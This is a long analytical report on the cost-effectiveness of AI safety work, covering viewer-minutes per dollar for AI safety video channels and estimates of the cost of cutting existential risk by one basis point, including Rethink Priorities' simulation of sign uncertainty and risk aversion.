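| The AI Risk Network | 140 | 8 | 0.46 |
| The Inside View | 60 | 7 | 0.27 |
| Robert Miles | 32 | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 30 | 5 | 0.16 |
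| Doom Debates | 20 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Trazzi's TikTok account | 18 | 217 | 0.85 |

The weighted ranking puts AI Species and Cognitive Revolution at the top, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Miles gained the most from the weights. The Inside View dropped from about 60 minutes per dollar to 12.

Rational Animations came eighth both times. Trazzi was surprised that the channel with the most views ranked so low, and attributed this to its audience weight of 4. But it also ranks eighth with no weights, because by Abramovitch's account it has spent more than all the other channels combined. The weights didn't help, since with fidelity at 0.5 or less, its adjusted score can't exceed about 60.

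Some of the other rankings rest on bad data. Trazzi pointed out that the study got his TikTok viewing time wrong by a factor of ten. He also put the cost at $8,000, for the four weeks his grant had covered, while Abramovitch maintained that it was $26,000, for thirteen weeks of work. Even at the higher cost, Trazzi's count of 4.15 million minutes gives 160 minutes per dollar, which would lift the account from last place to fifth. The Future of Life Institute's 17 million views were for its whole channel, and Trazzi counted only about 1 million for the podcast. If the $500,000 cost covers just the podcast, the podcast got 2 views per dollar, not 35.

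Abramovitch and Chen say that a good channel produces 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. That range fits the unweighted column better, since Cognitive Revolution's weight of about 2.4 would raise its figure to nearly 600. For comparison, they estimate that paying people the world's average wage to watch buys 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting a video on YouTube buys about 8. A Super Bowl advert also buys 8, or 24 if American viewers count triple. None of these comparison figures includes the cost of making the video.

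### Minutes or views

The TikTok account ranks first by views, by a factor of six, but last or nearly last by minutes. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, said that short videos did poorly in the study because of the metric it used, and the table supports his claim.

Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that trade, but he was fairly confident he would choose 5 or 6 million hour-long viewings over the 100 million short ones. This implies that an hour is worth at least 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes. If value were strictly proportional to viewing time, an hour would be worth 30 times as much, so he accepts some diminishing returns but thinks proportionality is a close enough approximation.

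Dickens thinks the returns fall much faster. He suggested valuing a view by the logarithm of the minutes watched, so that going from 10 minutes to 20 adds only as much as going from 5 to 10. He couldn't calculate this because the channels have only total watch time, not each viewer's. A rough version multiplies views per dollar by ln(1 + average minutes per view). AI in Context and AI Species still lead, the Future of Life Institute passes Cognitive Revolution, and the TikTok account rises to about sixth. With Trazzi's corrected watch time, the TikTok account would come first. This overstates its value, since a small share of viewers supply most of the minutes, and taking the logarithm of each viewer's minutes would discount them heavily.

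Advertising prices offer some outside evidence. Spartz earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. He also said advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip, which he takes as a sign that short-form creators have little influence over their audience. His figures support Abramovitch on very short clips and Dickens on very long videos.

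### What the minutes are for

A few days after the study appeared, Trazzi (2025) argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that viewing time is the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. Abramovitch had written in the comments that a funder really wants to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments. Trazzi wrote that the top channel by that standard was not on the list.

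He meant Siliconversations, a small channel that released a video in May 2025 asking viewers to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI, a campaign group. The video led to at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A joint video by Rational Animations and ControlAI drew 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to. He thinks this is because Siliconversations spent its whole video asking viewers to send emails.

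Trazzi's alternative drops minutes altogether:

quality-adjusted views = views × audience quality × fidelity × alignment × successful calls to action per view

He then adds factors for neglectedness and originality, which would also have to be judged. He doubts the formula too, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Emails are easy to count, but a formula based on them would favour channels that ask viewers to do the easiest thing.

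Abramovitch defends viewing minutes as a measure because, he says, people often need one to three years of contact with a set of ideas before they change careers. He asked his critics when they had last acted because of a video under a minute long. One of them, Matt Brooks, replied that almost nobody acts on a 30-minute video either. He thinks short clips are valuable because watching them leads the platform to show people more of the same. Chen thought short videos were better at introducing the subject but worse at prompting action or informing people who already work in the field.

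To lower existential risk, a minute of viewing has to change what somebody believes, the belief has to change what they do, and their action has to change research or policy. People have measured parts of the first two steps. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places stories in the press, reported surveys in which 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. He applied that rate to audience figures, which he thinks may be too high, and estimated that 1.8 million people had changed their minds. The Siliconversations emails are evidence on the second step.

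In a December 2025 retrospective on its own channel, 80,000 Hours said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed their behaviour. It guessed that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Another commenter on the study compared viewer minutes to bednets handed out rather than malaria cases averted. The comparison is too favourable to viewer minutes, because researchers have measured how much nets reduce malaria, but nobody has measured how much a minute of video lowers existential risk.

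### The next channel

Mox has used an average of this kind to recruit for a three-month fellowship in which twenty creators would make AI safety videos full-time. It said in its pitch that each dollar yields about 120 viewer minutes, which is close to the simple average of about 140 for the ten channels in the table. A simple average counts each channel equally, whatever it spent, but more than half the money in the sample went to Rational Animations, which got about 30 minutes per dollar.

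Abramovitch notes that he measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas a funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. He also left out future growth, which he thought too subjective. The host of Doom Debates, a show near the bottom of every ranking, objected that most of its value lies in the chance that it becomes huge.

For a newcomer, the sample errs in the other direction because it consists of channels that people had heard of. Jamie Harris, a commenter, pointed out that judging video as an intervention requires counting the failed attempts too. Spartz wrote in a Manifund comment that a YouTube channel normally needs years to gain real traction. If one fellow in ten matched AI in Context's 360 minutes per dollar and the other nine managed 5 each, the group would average about 40 with equal budgets. Nearly all of that would come from one person, whom nobody could have identified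 beforehand.

AI in Context was itself a new channel, though it could announce its first video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. By the time of the retrospective, that video had 8.9 million views and had cost $0.11 per hour watched, or about 545 minutes per dollar. The second video, made by the same team in the same style, cost $0.39 per hour, or about 150 minutes per dollar. Before the first video's release, 80,000 Hours had expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. With viewers watching for about nine minutes each, as they did on average, that would have been one to three minutes per dollar, less than the 8 that YouTube promotion buys.

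## Estimates of what it costs to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points

Several people have skipped the intermediate units and directly estimated the cost of reducing existential risk, in dollars per basis point (0.01 percentage points). Their figures run from about $2 million to more than $70 billion, partly because they disagree about how much safety work achieves and partly because they are answering different questions.

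In 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), asked on its forum how much the movement should spend to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points (one basis point). NunoSempere lists the main answers, along with a figure that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave in an interview.

| Who | Price per basis point | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
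| Linch Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling about the grants on offer |
| Khorton, a forum user | $3.5 billion | Saving 700,000 people alive today at $5,000 each |
| Ajeya Cotra | $20 billion | $200 trillion per world saved, divided by 10,000 |
| NunoSempere, in an earlier answer | $70 billion and upwards | The same $5,000, with future people added |

Zhang was comfortable funding a project at $100 million per basis point of risk reduced if the estimate was solid. He would go up to about $300 million for an urgent project, and he leaned against funding anything at $1 billion. He got the lowest figure by working backwards from a project that people had recently come to think worth funding. In September 2022 he added that the numbers were off-the-cuff and not at all robust, and that he saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them. He also worried that others would build too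 much on them. According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa's unpublished prices for "everything in EA" start from Zhang's range.

The $70 billion comes from adding up future years, each worth 5% less than the one before. The sum is 7 billion people × $5,000 ÷ 5% × 0.01%. This counts $5,000 for every person in every year, although $5,000 is supposed to be the cost of saving a whole life. Counting it once per life, with lives of 70 years, gives about $4.5 billion, so at that discount rate future people add little to Khorton's figure. At a rate near zero, the amount they add far exceeds it. With 10 billion people, $10,000 each and a discount rate of 0.01% a year, the original formula gives $100 trillion.

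### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

The largest figures are estimates of what the reduction is worth. Cutting the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would save an expected 34,000 of the 340 million people in the United States. At the usual $10 million per life, that is worth $340 billion to Americans alone. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* cites an earlier model in which society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid-19, assuming the disease would kill 0.44% of people. That is 0.64% of GDP per basis point, or about $135 billion for the American economy of the time.

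Khorton asked more narrowly how much a donor could pay per basis point and still save lives as cheaply as a good global health charity. The answer helps donors choose between funding malaria nets and reducing existential risk. Cotra's $20 billion figure belongs to the same comparison, as NunoSempere points out, but it started from the cost of a project. To find out whether work on the long-term future could absorb very large sums, Open Philanthropy made a deliberately cautious estimate for research into faster responses to new pathogens. Cotra thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective than this research. A basis point of risk corresponds to 800,000 present lives, so $20 billion works out to $25,000 per life. That is five times the price of saving a life through global health, so the spending is more cost-effective than global health only if future people count for a good deal.

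A donor can't choose an existential-risk project from either kind of figure alone, because the choice depends on the price of the best one available. NunoSempere illustrates this with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in mental health and productivity, and he would probably have paid $6,000 if he had no alternative. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been a waste.

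*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* converts estimates like Zhang's from dollars per basis point of risk reduction to dollars per present life saved. It puts the funding bar for existential-risk work at $125 to $1,250 per life, which matches Zhang's $100 million to $1 billion divided by 800,000, or 0.01% of about 8 billion people. Its figure for AI risk is $375, or $300 million per basis point, compared with $450 for animal welfare and $4,500 for global health. On those numbers, saving a present life through AI work costs one-twelfth as much as through malaria nets. The essay still calls existential-risk work only approximately as cost-effective as near-term work, and concludes that giving it strong priority may depend on caring about future people. That caution is sensible, given how Zhang described his own figures.

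The cost of each further reduction in risk also rises as total spending grows. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* quotes a view that the first percentage point might cost $10 billion and the next one $100 billion or more. That would average $100 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) for the first percentage point and at least $1 billion per basis point for the next. A funder with $5 billion should therefore refuse some projects that a funder with $100 billion should accept, even if they agree about every project's merits.

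### The AI safety community as a single project

NunoSempere tried to replace gut feeling with a calculation. He says he probably couldn't produce it today because he has lost the "youthful innocence" to think it worth the effort.

He wanted a benchmark for new projects to beat. For global health, GiveWell uses GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and can absorb a lot of money before its results get worse. He first considered the Long-Term Future Fund, but its returns fall steeply as it grows, and it spends only about an hour on each grant. He also thought its value could vary a hundredfold between years. He settled on funding talented people to do technical safety research, as the training programme MATS does, and estimated the cost with his four-input model, which divides the total cost of the AI safety community by the risk it has removed.

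A reader can rebuild the result by hand by treating every input as log-normal, with the published ends as a 90% range.

| Input | 90% range | Median | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 to 10,000 | 1,732 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 | $102,470 | 2.1 |
| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years | 4.58 years | 2.3 |
| Existential risk removed | 1 to 200 basis points | 14.1 basis points | 200 |

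1. Multiply the first three medians. The community has cost about $813 million.
2. Divide by 14.1. The median cost is $57.5 million per basis point.
3. Combine the four widths by the rule for independent log-normals. The top of the answer's range is 636 times the bottom.
4. The median of a log-normal sits midway between the ends on a logarithmic scale, so each end is √636, or about 25 times, away from it. The range is $2.3 million to $1.45 billion.

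The published range, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, is close to the rebuilt one, but the published median of $27 million is less than half the rebuilt median. The likely cause is again a beta distribution for the risk removed. It would fit the same stated range as the log-normal, but its median would be about a third of 1%, more than twice the log-normal's 0.14%.

Knowing the exact amount of risk removed would narrow the range from a factor of 636 to a factor of 40, while knowing the exact headcount would narrow it only to a factor of 226.

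The calculation draws the headcount and the risk removed independently, which is hard to defend. The upper limit of 10,000 people includes researchers whose work helps with safety but isn't labelled as safety research, and a community counted that broadly should have removed more risk than one of 300 people. If the logarithms of the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the median stays at $57.5 million but the range narrows to about $5 million to $640 million. The range narrows because the calculation divides one input by the other, so their errors partly cancel.

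Most of SoGive's doubts about the four inputs suggest that the true cost is lower than estimated. The exception is the cost per person, which may be higher and would raise the estimate. If every input were off by a factor of two in the direction SoGive suspected, the median would fall from $57.5 million to about $14 million. This fourfold drop is much smaller than the estimate's own range.

The model also assumes that a new researcher will have the average impact of everyone so far. NunoSempere argues that MATS probably does at least as well as that average, because it selects for unusual technical talent and most of the community's impact may come from a few such people. But the early researchers may have taken the easiest problems. If the cost of reducing risk by a percentage point really does rise tenfold after the first, a historical average is a poor guide to what a donor's next million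 dollars would achieve.

### Mean cost and mean benefit per dollar

For a skewed estimate like this one, "the average cost of a basis point" can mean two very different numbers. Suppose a basis point is equally likely to cost $1 million or $100 million. Someone who has promised to buy exactly one expects to pay $50.5 million. A donor with $100 million to spend will get either 100 basis points or one, so they expect to buy 50.5, at about $2 million each.

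Both calculations are correct. The buyer who has promised to achieve the reduction spends a hundred times as much in the expensive case, so that case dominates the mean cost. The donor spends the same amount in both cases, and nearly all of the expected benefit comes from the cheap one.

With log-normal inputs the two means sit at equal distances on either side of the median. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the cost, then

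mean cost = median × exp(σ²/2)

cost implied by mean benefit = median ÷ exp(σ²/2).

A 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so σ in the rebuilt model is ln(636) ÷ 3.29, or about 1.96, and exp(σ²/2) is about 6.9.

| Measure, per basis point | Log-normal rebuild | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $58 million | $27 million |
| Mean cost | $394 million | $94 billion |
| Cost implied by mean benefit per dollar | $8.4 million | $7.4 million |

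Changing the shape of one input's distribution multiplies the mean cost by about 240 but barely changes the cost implied by the mean benefit. This is because the draws near zero that inflate the mean cost add almost nothing to the mean benefit.

The last row of the table is the right figure for a risk-neutral donor with a fixed budget, who values the hundredth basis point as much as the first. The median is a better guide to what will probably happen, since only about one draw in six gives a cost of $8.4 million or less.

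That low figure depends on the optimistic end of the range for how much risk the community removed. In the rebuilt model, nearly half of the expected benefit comes from draws in which the community removed more than 2% of existential risk. About 27% comes from draws above 5%, although NunoSempere thought the true figure was definitely below 5%. Removing the draws above 5% raises the cost per basis point from $8.4 million to $11.4 million. Allowing for the correlation between headcount and risk removed raises it more, from $8.4 million to about $20 million.

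Greater uncertainty can also make the research look more cost-effective when the cost is calculated from the mean benefit. If a less certain modeller widens the range for the reduction in risk from 0.01%–2% to 0.005%–4%, the median cost stays the same, but the cost implied by the mean benefit falls from $8.4 million to $3.9 million. This is mathematically correct if the wider range honestly reflects the modeller's beliefs, so a donor should ask where the top of the range came from before trusting the mean. In this model, it came from one person's sense of what would be too high.

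### If the community has made things worse

All of these figures assume that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk, but NunoSempere isn't sure that it has. By telling people that AI will be powerful, the community may have attracted investors and companies who care more about their own gains than about the danger. He notes that the rationality community, an online movement closely tied to AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies' success then attracted less scrupulous imitators, and he counts Mistral and Inflection AI among them.

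He models only the positive part of the effect because he considers technical safety research relatively harmless. That is reasonable for a research grant, but the model's 0.01% to 2% range covers the effect of the whole community, including people who founded companies and raised awareness. If there were a one-in-four chance that the community's effect had been equally large but harmful, the expected benefit would halve and the cost estimate would rise from $8.4 million to about $17 million.

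NunoSempere offers donors three ways to respond. They can fund only work that seems hard to misuse, such as interpretability, though safety research can still advertise how powerful AI may become. They can accept some chance of doing harm. Or they can reason that AI already has everyone's attention, so more safety work can add little to it. The last argument is fairly convincing in 2026, but it undermines the model in another way. If the community's past and future effects differ in sign, dividing past cost by past risk removed does not predict what the next grant will buy.

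### An ambitious price and an upper limit

On either side of this benchmark NunoSempere places a threshold that needs no estimate of what safety work has achieved.

The lower estimate starts from the money available. He put the total that funders might devote to existential risk at $3 billion to $15 billion, and the risk over roughly the next century at 7% to 30%. Spending all of that money to eliminate the risk would be a good outcome. Dividing the money by the risk gives about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million. He thinks funders should be eager to take any opportunity at that price.

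This figure is the average price per basis point at which the money would last until the risk was gone. It gives no reason to think that risk can be reduced at that price. The threshold also depends on total funding, and would double if funding doubled. Coefficient Giving's AI grants alone, at the rate expected for 2026, would use up the low end of his funding range in three years.

For the upper limit, he imagined the largest effort humanity could mount against a threat less obvious than an approaching asteroid. It would employ 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 each per year, and cut the risk from 100% to zero. Multiplying the medians of these three ranges gives a total cost of about $32 trillion, or about $3 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points), with a range of $400 million to $23 billion.

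| Threshold | Cost per basis point | What a donor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious price | $5.4 million | Fund enthusiastically if the project costs less |
| Technical safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Fund if the project costs less, depending on the donor's preferences |
| Upper limit | About $3 billion | Do not fund if the project costs more |

NunoSempere concedes that a limit on what humanity would pay does not strictly bind a small donor, who might care more about the future than most people do. He keeps the limit because a project that costs more than $3 billion per basis point could not solve the problem even with the whole world's effort behind it, which he takes as a warning sign of gross inefficiency. The limit is very loose, and all of Zhang's range falls below it. Cotra's $20 billion is more than six times the limit, though still within the limit's wide uncertainty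 range.

The thresholds also mix means and medians. The $5.4 million is a mean cost (the median is $4.2 million), while the $3 billion is a median (the mean is $6.6 billion). Those gaps matter little, but for technical safety research the choice of average determines whether the work looks worth funding. Its published mean cost of $94 billion is about thirty times the upper limit, so by that measure a donor should definitely not fund it. Calculated from its mean benefit, the cost is $7.4 million, close to the $5.4 million at which funders should be enthusiastic. The calculation from mean benefit is the right one for a donor with a fixed budget, provided that the thresholds are calculated the same way. This lowers the $5.4 million threshold to about $3.5 million, roughly half what the research costs.

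### A project outside AI, and the bar it had to clear

Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* gives a bottom-up estimate for comparison. Rethink Priorities was deciding whether to help start a group that would test ways of producing food quickly after a nuclear war, when smoke might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. The possible methods included greenhouses, seaweed and protein extracted from leaves. One researcher with no background in the subject spent about 10 hours on the first version in 2022, then another 5 to 10 hours revising it after comments from specialists.

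The model has four main inputs:

- existential risk from nuclear war this century: about 0.18%, or 18 basis points
- chance that a series of trials leads governments or philanthropists to have strong food plans: 15% to 60%
- share of the risk that such plans would remove if nuclear winter came: 5% to 30%
- cost of the trials: $10 million to $100 million

The researcher described the second and third as intuition. The headline result is $260 million per basis point, with a 70% interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The researcher warned that this wasn't a true 70% interval, because not all the inputs had 70% ranges, and placed only limited weight on the model.

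The stated inputs seem to imply a lower cost. The midpoints of the ranges multiply to 18 × 37.5% × 17.5%, or about 1.2 basis points, for $55 million. That is about $47 million per basis point, less than a fifth of the $260 million headline estimate. The gap may come from how the researcher read the result from the Guesstimate model. The model gave a different figure at each refresh, sometimes a negative one, so the researcher refreshed it 11 times, leaving out negative results, and took the median of the displayed values. Guesstimate normally displays a cell's mean. If the researcher recorded that mean, the $260 million is a mean cost, which is unstable for the same reason as the $94 billion estimate for AI safety research.

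Rethink Priorities compared the project with a median bar of $500 million per basis point and a stricter one of $100 million. The project clears only the median bar at $260 million but would clear both at $47 million, so the difference could change a decision. Both bars fall within Zhang's range from the year before. Zhang was a colleague whom the researcher thanked for comments, so the bars are probably not independent evidence about what a basis point should cost. By the time the post appeared, the researcher thought changes in available funding had made the bars out of date.

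The project met the threshold but was not started. The researcher advised against it, partly because specialist groups already worked on the problem and partly because an earlier idea, cheap and highly protective equipment for pandemics, had looked about ten times as cost-effective. The equipment would therefore cost roughly $26 million per basis point. But the intervals for both projects span a factor of a thousand, so a tenfold difference between the estimates is only weak evidence that the equipment is more cost-effective.

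In the default settings of another of the organisation's models, which was built to compare causes, spending $8 billion to $20 billion cuts existential risk by 0.6%, with some chance of increasing it instead. NunoSempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the correct figure is $133 million to $333 million. He adds that the organisation meant the settings as an illustration, not a proposed threshold.

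The specialists who commented on the food estimate came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that works on such foods. ALLFED's published estimates of its own cost-effectiveness are about 100 times as optimistic, which would mean something like $2.6 million per basis point. Rethink Priorities traced most of the gap to two inputs. ALLFED's survey of researchers gave a 1% to 90% chance that a full-scale nuclear war becomes an existential catastrophe, while the food model used 0.12% to 2%. The geometric means of the endpoints differ by a factor of about 19. ALLFED was also two to five times as optimistic about how much of the risk such projects could remove. Together, the two differences multiply to a factor of roughly 40 to 100.

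## Rethink Priorities' simulation with a chance of no effect and a chance of harm

Rethink Priorities' simulation includes the chance of harm, which NunoSempere left out of his calculation. This makes it possible to work through sign uncertainty (doubt about whether a project does good or harm on balance) with numbers.

Rethink Priorities (2023) released the simulation as a web tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, to compare projects in global health, farmed-animal welfare and existential risk reduction. Users pick a project, adjust the range for each input and get a result in "DALYs averted" per $1,000. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

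The team wanted people to see how their assumptions lead to uncertainty about the result. It called the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons and said the results could influence people's beliefs but shouldn't determine them.

### One draw of the simulation

For an existential-risk project, each of the 150,000 draws runs roughly as follows.

1. Draw the project's cost and the size of its effect on yearly risk from the user's ranges.
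2. Decide at random whether the project affects the risk at all and, if it does, whether it lowers or raises it.
3. Decide at random whether a catastrophe happens in the next few decades, with the project and without it.
4. If the project made no difference, record zero. If it prevented an extinction, record the years of life that people go on to live. If it caused one, record the same kind of total as a loss.
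5. Divide by the cost.

Smaller catastrophes, which kill many people without ending the species, go through the same steps.

Rethink Priorities wanted some draws to show wasted money and some to show harm, because it also meant to calculate what a project is worth to donors who particularly dislike those outcomes. Cutting every result by 30% would be a simpler way to account for a 30% chance of failure and would give the same mean, but every draw would then show a modest success.

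### The small AI project

The tool came with ready-made examples, including a small-scale AI misalignment project and an AI misalignment megaproject costing at least $8 billion. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The written overview doesn't list the examples' settings, but users who copied them from the tool report a 96.4% chance that the small project has no effect, a 97.3% chance that the megaproject has none, and a 70% chance that any effect is good. One user recorded the megaproject's harmful effect as 30% of the size of its good one.

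The discussion of the model gives these figures some support. When a reader complained that $8 billion bought only a 3% chance of success, Rethink Priorities defended the pessimism without correcting the number. The 3% is actually the rounded chance of any effect, good or bad, and the chance of a good effect is 1.9%.

At 96.4%, the small project's draws divide like this:

| Effect on risk | Probability | Draws out of 150,000 |
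|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 1.08% | 1,620 |
| None | 96.4% | 144,600 |
| Lowers it | 2.52% | 3,780 |

All the harmful draws fall in the lowest 5% of results and all the beneficial ones in the highest 5%, so the 90% interval runs from zero to zero. The expected value comes entirely from draws outside that interval. For the megaproject, even the 95% interval runs from zero to zero.

Whether that expected value is positive depends on how much damage a backfire does. If G is the benefit when the small project works and H is the loss when it backfires, then

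expected value = 0.036 × (0.7 × G − 0.3 × H).

This turns negative once H is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times G.

| Harm relative to good | Expected value, as a share of G |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (the reported megaproject default) | +2.2% |
| 1 | +1.4% |
| 2 | +0.4% |
| 2.33 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.7% |

The 96.4% chance of no effect doesn't determine whether the project's expected value is positive or negative. Halving the chance of an effect halves the expected value, but changing either the chance that an effect is good or the relative size of the harm can reverse its sign. At the default harm, the project is worth funding if an effect has at least a 23% chance of being good. If a backfire did five times as much damage as a success did good, that chance would have to exceed 83%.

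The AI projects' positive estimates therefore depend heavily on the 30% setting, which has little justification. The team admits that its process for choosing defaults "wasn't always principled or systematic". Anyone who shares NunoSempere's worry that safety advocates helped to start the race between AI companies could reasonably choose a much larger harm.

### A mean that changes sign from run to run

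Even when the project lowers the risk, the result of a draw is usually zero, because the catastrophe either would not have happened or happens anyway. One reader quoted the tool's expected reduction in existential risk from the small project as 0.000001 to 0.000055 (0.01 to 0.55 basis points). If every draw got that reduction, a run of 150,000 draws would contain between 0.15 and 8 averted extinctions on average. If the reduction applies only in the 2.5% of draws where the project works, the average is at most 0.2, and most runs would contain none.

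Another commenter, Dan, guessed that a typical project has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. A run would then contain 1.5 such draws on average, and 22% of runs would contain none. A run's mean would depend on one, two or three histories, and it could be negative if one of them was a backfire.

When the team allowed for a long future, the mean swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, and settled only after billions of draws. Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview, explained that the most extreme draw can decide the sign of the whole average. If a project backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs might have a negative mean, so a negative mean from one run is little evidence against the project.

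The same problem can cause the simulation to miss a large benefit. A user testing a small biorisk project raised the speed of space colonisation to 90% of the speed of light and still never saw more than about 1,000 healthy life-years per $1,000. Rethink Priorities explained that the runs probably contained smaller catastrophes but no extinctions, so the results did not include the value of saving that larger future.

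Dan proposed splitting the model in two, so that the chance of averting extinction is calculated directly and all 150,000 draws go into estimating the value of survival. Michael Dickens, who had helped build the model as a contractor, said the team had considered calculating results directly but lacked the capacity. He later wrote code for this in his spare time, but had not tried to run the model on it. Shiller defended simulation as slower and noisier but more flexible, since a direct method can stop working when the model changes. Splitting the model would have been worth the effort for a project so unlikely to have an effect.

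### How the length of the future drives the result

By default, the simulation stops counting in the year 3023 and keeps the population within what the Earth can support. Users can extend it. Beyond a certain point people then spread through space at a constant speed in every direction, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Adding up that growing population over the years gives, approximately,

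life-years ∝ v³ × T⁴,

where v is the speed of expansion and T is how long the expansion lasts before extinction. Doubling the speed multiplies the value of survival by 8, and doubling the duration multiplies it by 16. Doubling the value of each life only doubles it. This fits Rethink Priorities' finding that speed and time to extinction matter more than anything else in the existential-risk calculation.

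As a result, unlikely futures can dominate the average. Giving humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting ten times as long adds ten times as much expected value as all the other cases combined. The team concluded that the averages are high because it could not rule such futures out.

The powers also make the result sensitive to correlations between inputs. The simulation draws every input independently, and the team warned that a link between backfiring and fast colonisation could make the expected value hugely negative. If expansion were twice as fast in the draws where the small project backfires, the future lost in those draws would be eight times as large. The default harm of 0.3 would then become 2.4, just past the break-even point of 2.33. No one has shown that such a link exists, but the team assumed independence only for simplicity.

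One commenter thought the defaults undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The team replied that users can enter their own assumptions, including expansion near the speed of light and a quintillion minds per star. It also argued that assuming a bigger future raises the average return but doesn't change the odds of waste or harm, so it would not reassure a donor who objects to those odds.

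### The results at the default settings

A user ran the ready-made projects and recorded the results. The last column shows the range across the tool's alternative weightings for risk-averse people.

| Project | Healthy life-years per $1,000 | Range across weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 1 to 2 |
| GiveWell's funding bar | 21 | 16 to 21 |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 | −10 to 73 |
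| Portfolio of biorisk projects | 132 | 0 to 132 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | −56 to 154 |
| Chicken welfare | 719 | 221 to 717 |

The chicken figure depends on the organisation's estimates of how much chickens can suffer. For the AI megaproject, more than 99.6% of draws showed no effect. The middle 99.9% of results accounted for 27 of the 154 healthy life-years, so the remaining 0.1%, about 150 draws, accounted for over 80% of the expected value.

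These results also cast doubt on the earlier, disputed estimate of $133 million to $333 million per basis point. That estimate is based on reading the megaproject's 0.6% cut in existential risk, for $8 billion to $20 billion, as 0.6 percentage points. If that reading were correct, at least 0.6% of draws should show an averted catastrophe, but fewer than 0.4% show any change.

The 0.6% is more likely a relative reduction, for example from a 10% risk to 9.94%. The megaproject would then remove 6 basis points of risk, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion per basis point. The estimate of 154 life-years per $1,000 also suggests a relative reduction. Sparing 8 billion people one basis point of extinction risk for 1,000 years is worth 800 million life-years, which would cost $5.2 billion at that rate. The cost would be lower if humanity was unlikely to last the whole period.

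### What risk aversion does to the estimate

A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving 10 lives for certain, but many people prefer the certain 10. The tool offers several ways to account for such preferences, each based on a different view of what the donor is trying to avoid.

Two of them apply to the difference the donor's own money makes. One ranks the possible differences from worst to best and gives the better ones less weight than their probability. The other weights each difference by its size, so losses count for more. Under both, a donor dislikes spending money to no effect, and causing harm even more.

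A third approach values a project by how much it changes the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened. A project certain to cut the risk by one basis point gets full credit, although it has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of making no difference to the outcome. The donor is averse only to uncertainty about whether the project lowers or raises the risk, which is a form of ambiguity aversion.

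The last approach considers how the whole world turns out, rather than the donor's own contribution, and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, such as extinction.

Laura Duffy set the tool's levels of risk aversion using her intuition and a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would take the gamble on 1,000 lives only if its chance of success was above 5%, which she treated as moderate risk aversion. A simple ranking rule fits their answer if it raises each probability to the power 1.54, because 0.05 to that power is about 0.01.

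For the small AI project, the rule lowers the weight on a good effect from 2.52% to 0.35% and raises the weight on a harmful effect from 1.08% to 1.66%. If the harm is 0.3 times as large as the good, the project's value falls from +2.2% of G to −0.15%. The calculation above counts any change in risk as an effect. If only extinctions actually averted count, at odds of 1 in 100,000, the rule cuts the weight of success by a factor of about 480.

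Applying the same rule to the state of the world has the opposite effect. If the risk of extinction is 10%, reducing it by one basis point is worth about 1.45 times as much as it would be without the rule. A risk-averse donor can have good reason either to avoid AI safety work or to give more to it, depending on whether they fear wasting their money or fear the catastrophe. That depends on the donor's values, so better data on AI would not settle it.

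### The comparison with malaria nets

A companion report in the same series tested twelve hypothetical existential-risk projects costing $100 million each. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, so space colonisation did not affect the results. Four of the projects show the pattern.

| Chance of an effect | Chance that the effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion, on average | Healthy life-years per $1,000 | With slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm | With stronger ambiguity aversion |
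|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 | Negative | Usually negative |
| 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 | Negative | Positive |
| 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 | Positive | Positive |
| 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 | Negative | Usually negative |

Malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation scored 19.1, so for a donor with no aversion to risk, a project has to remove about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as nets. That is about $670 million per basis point, which is within Linch Zhang's range.

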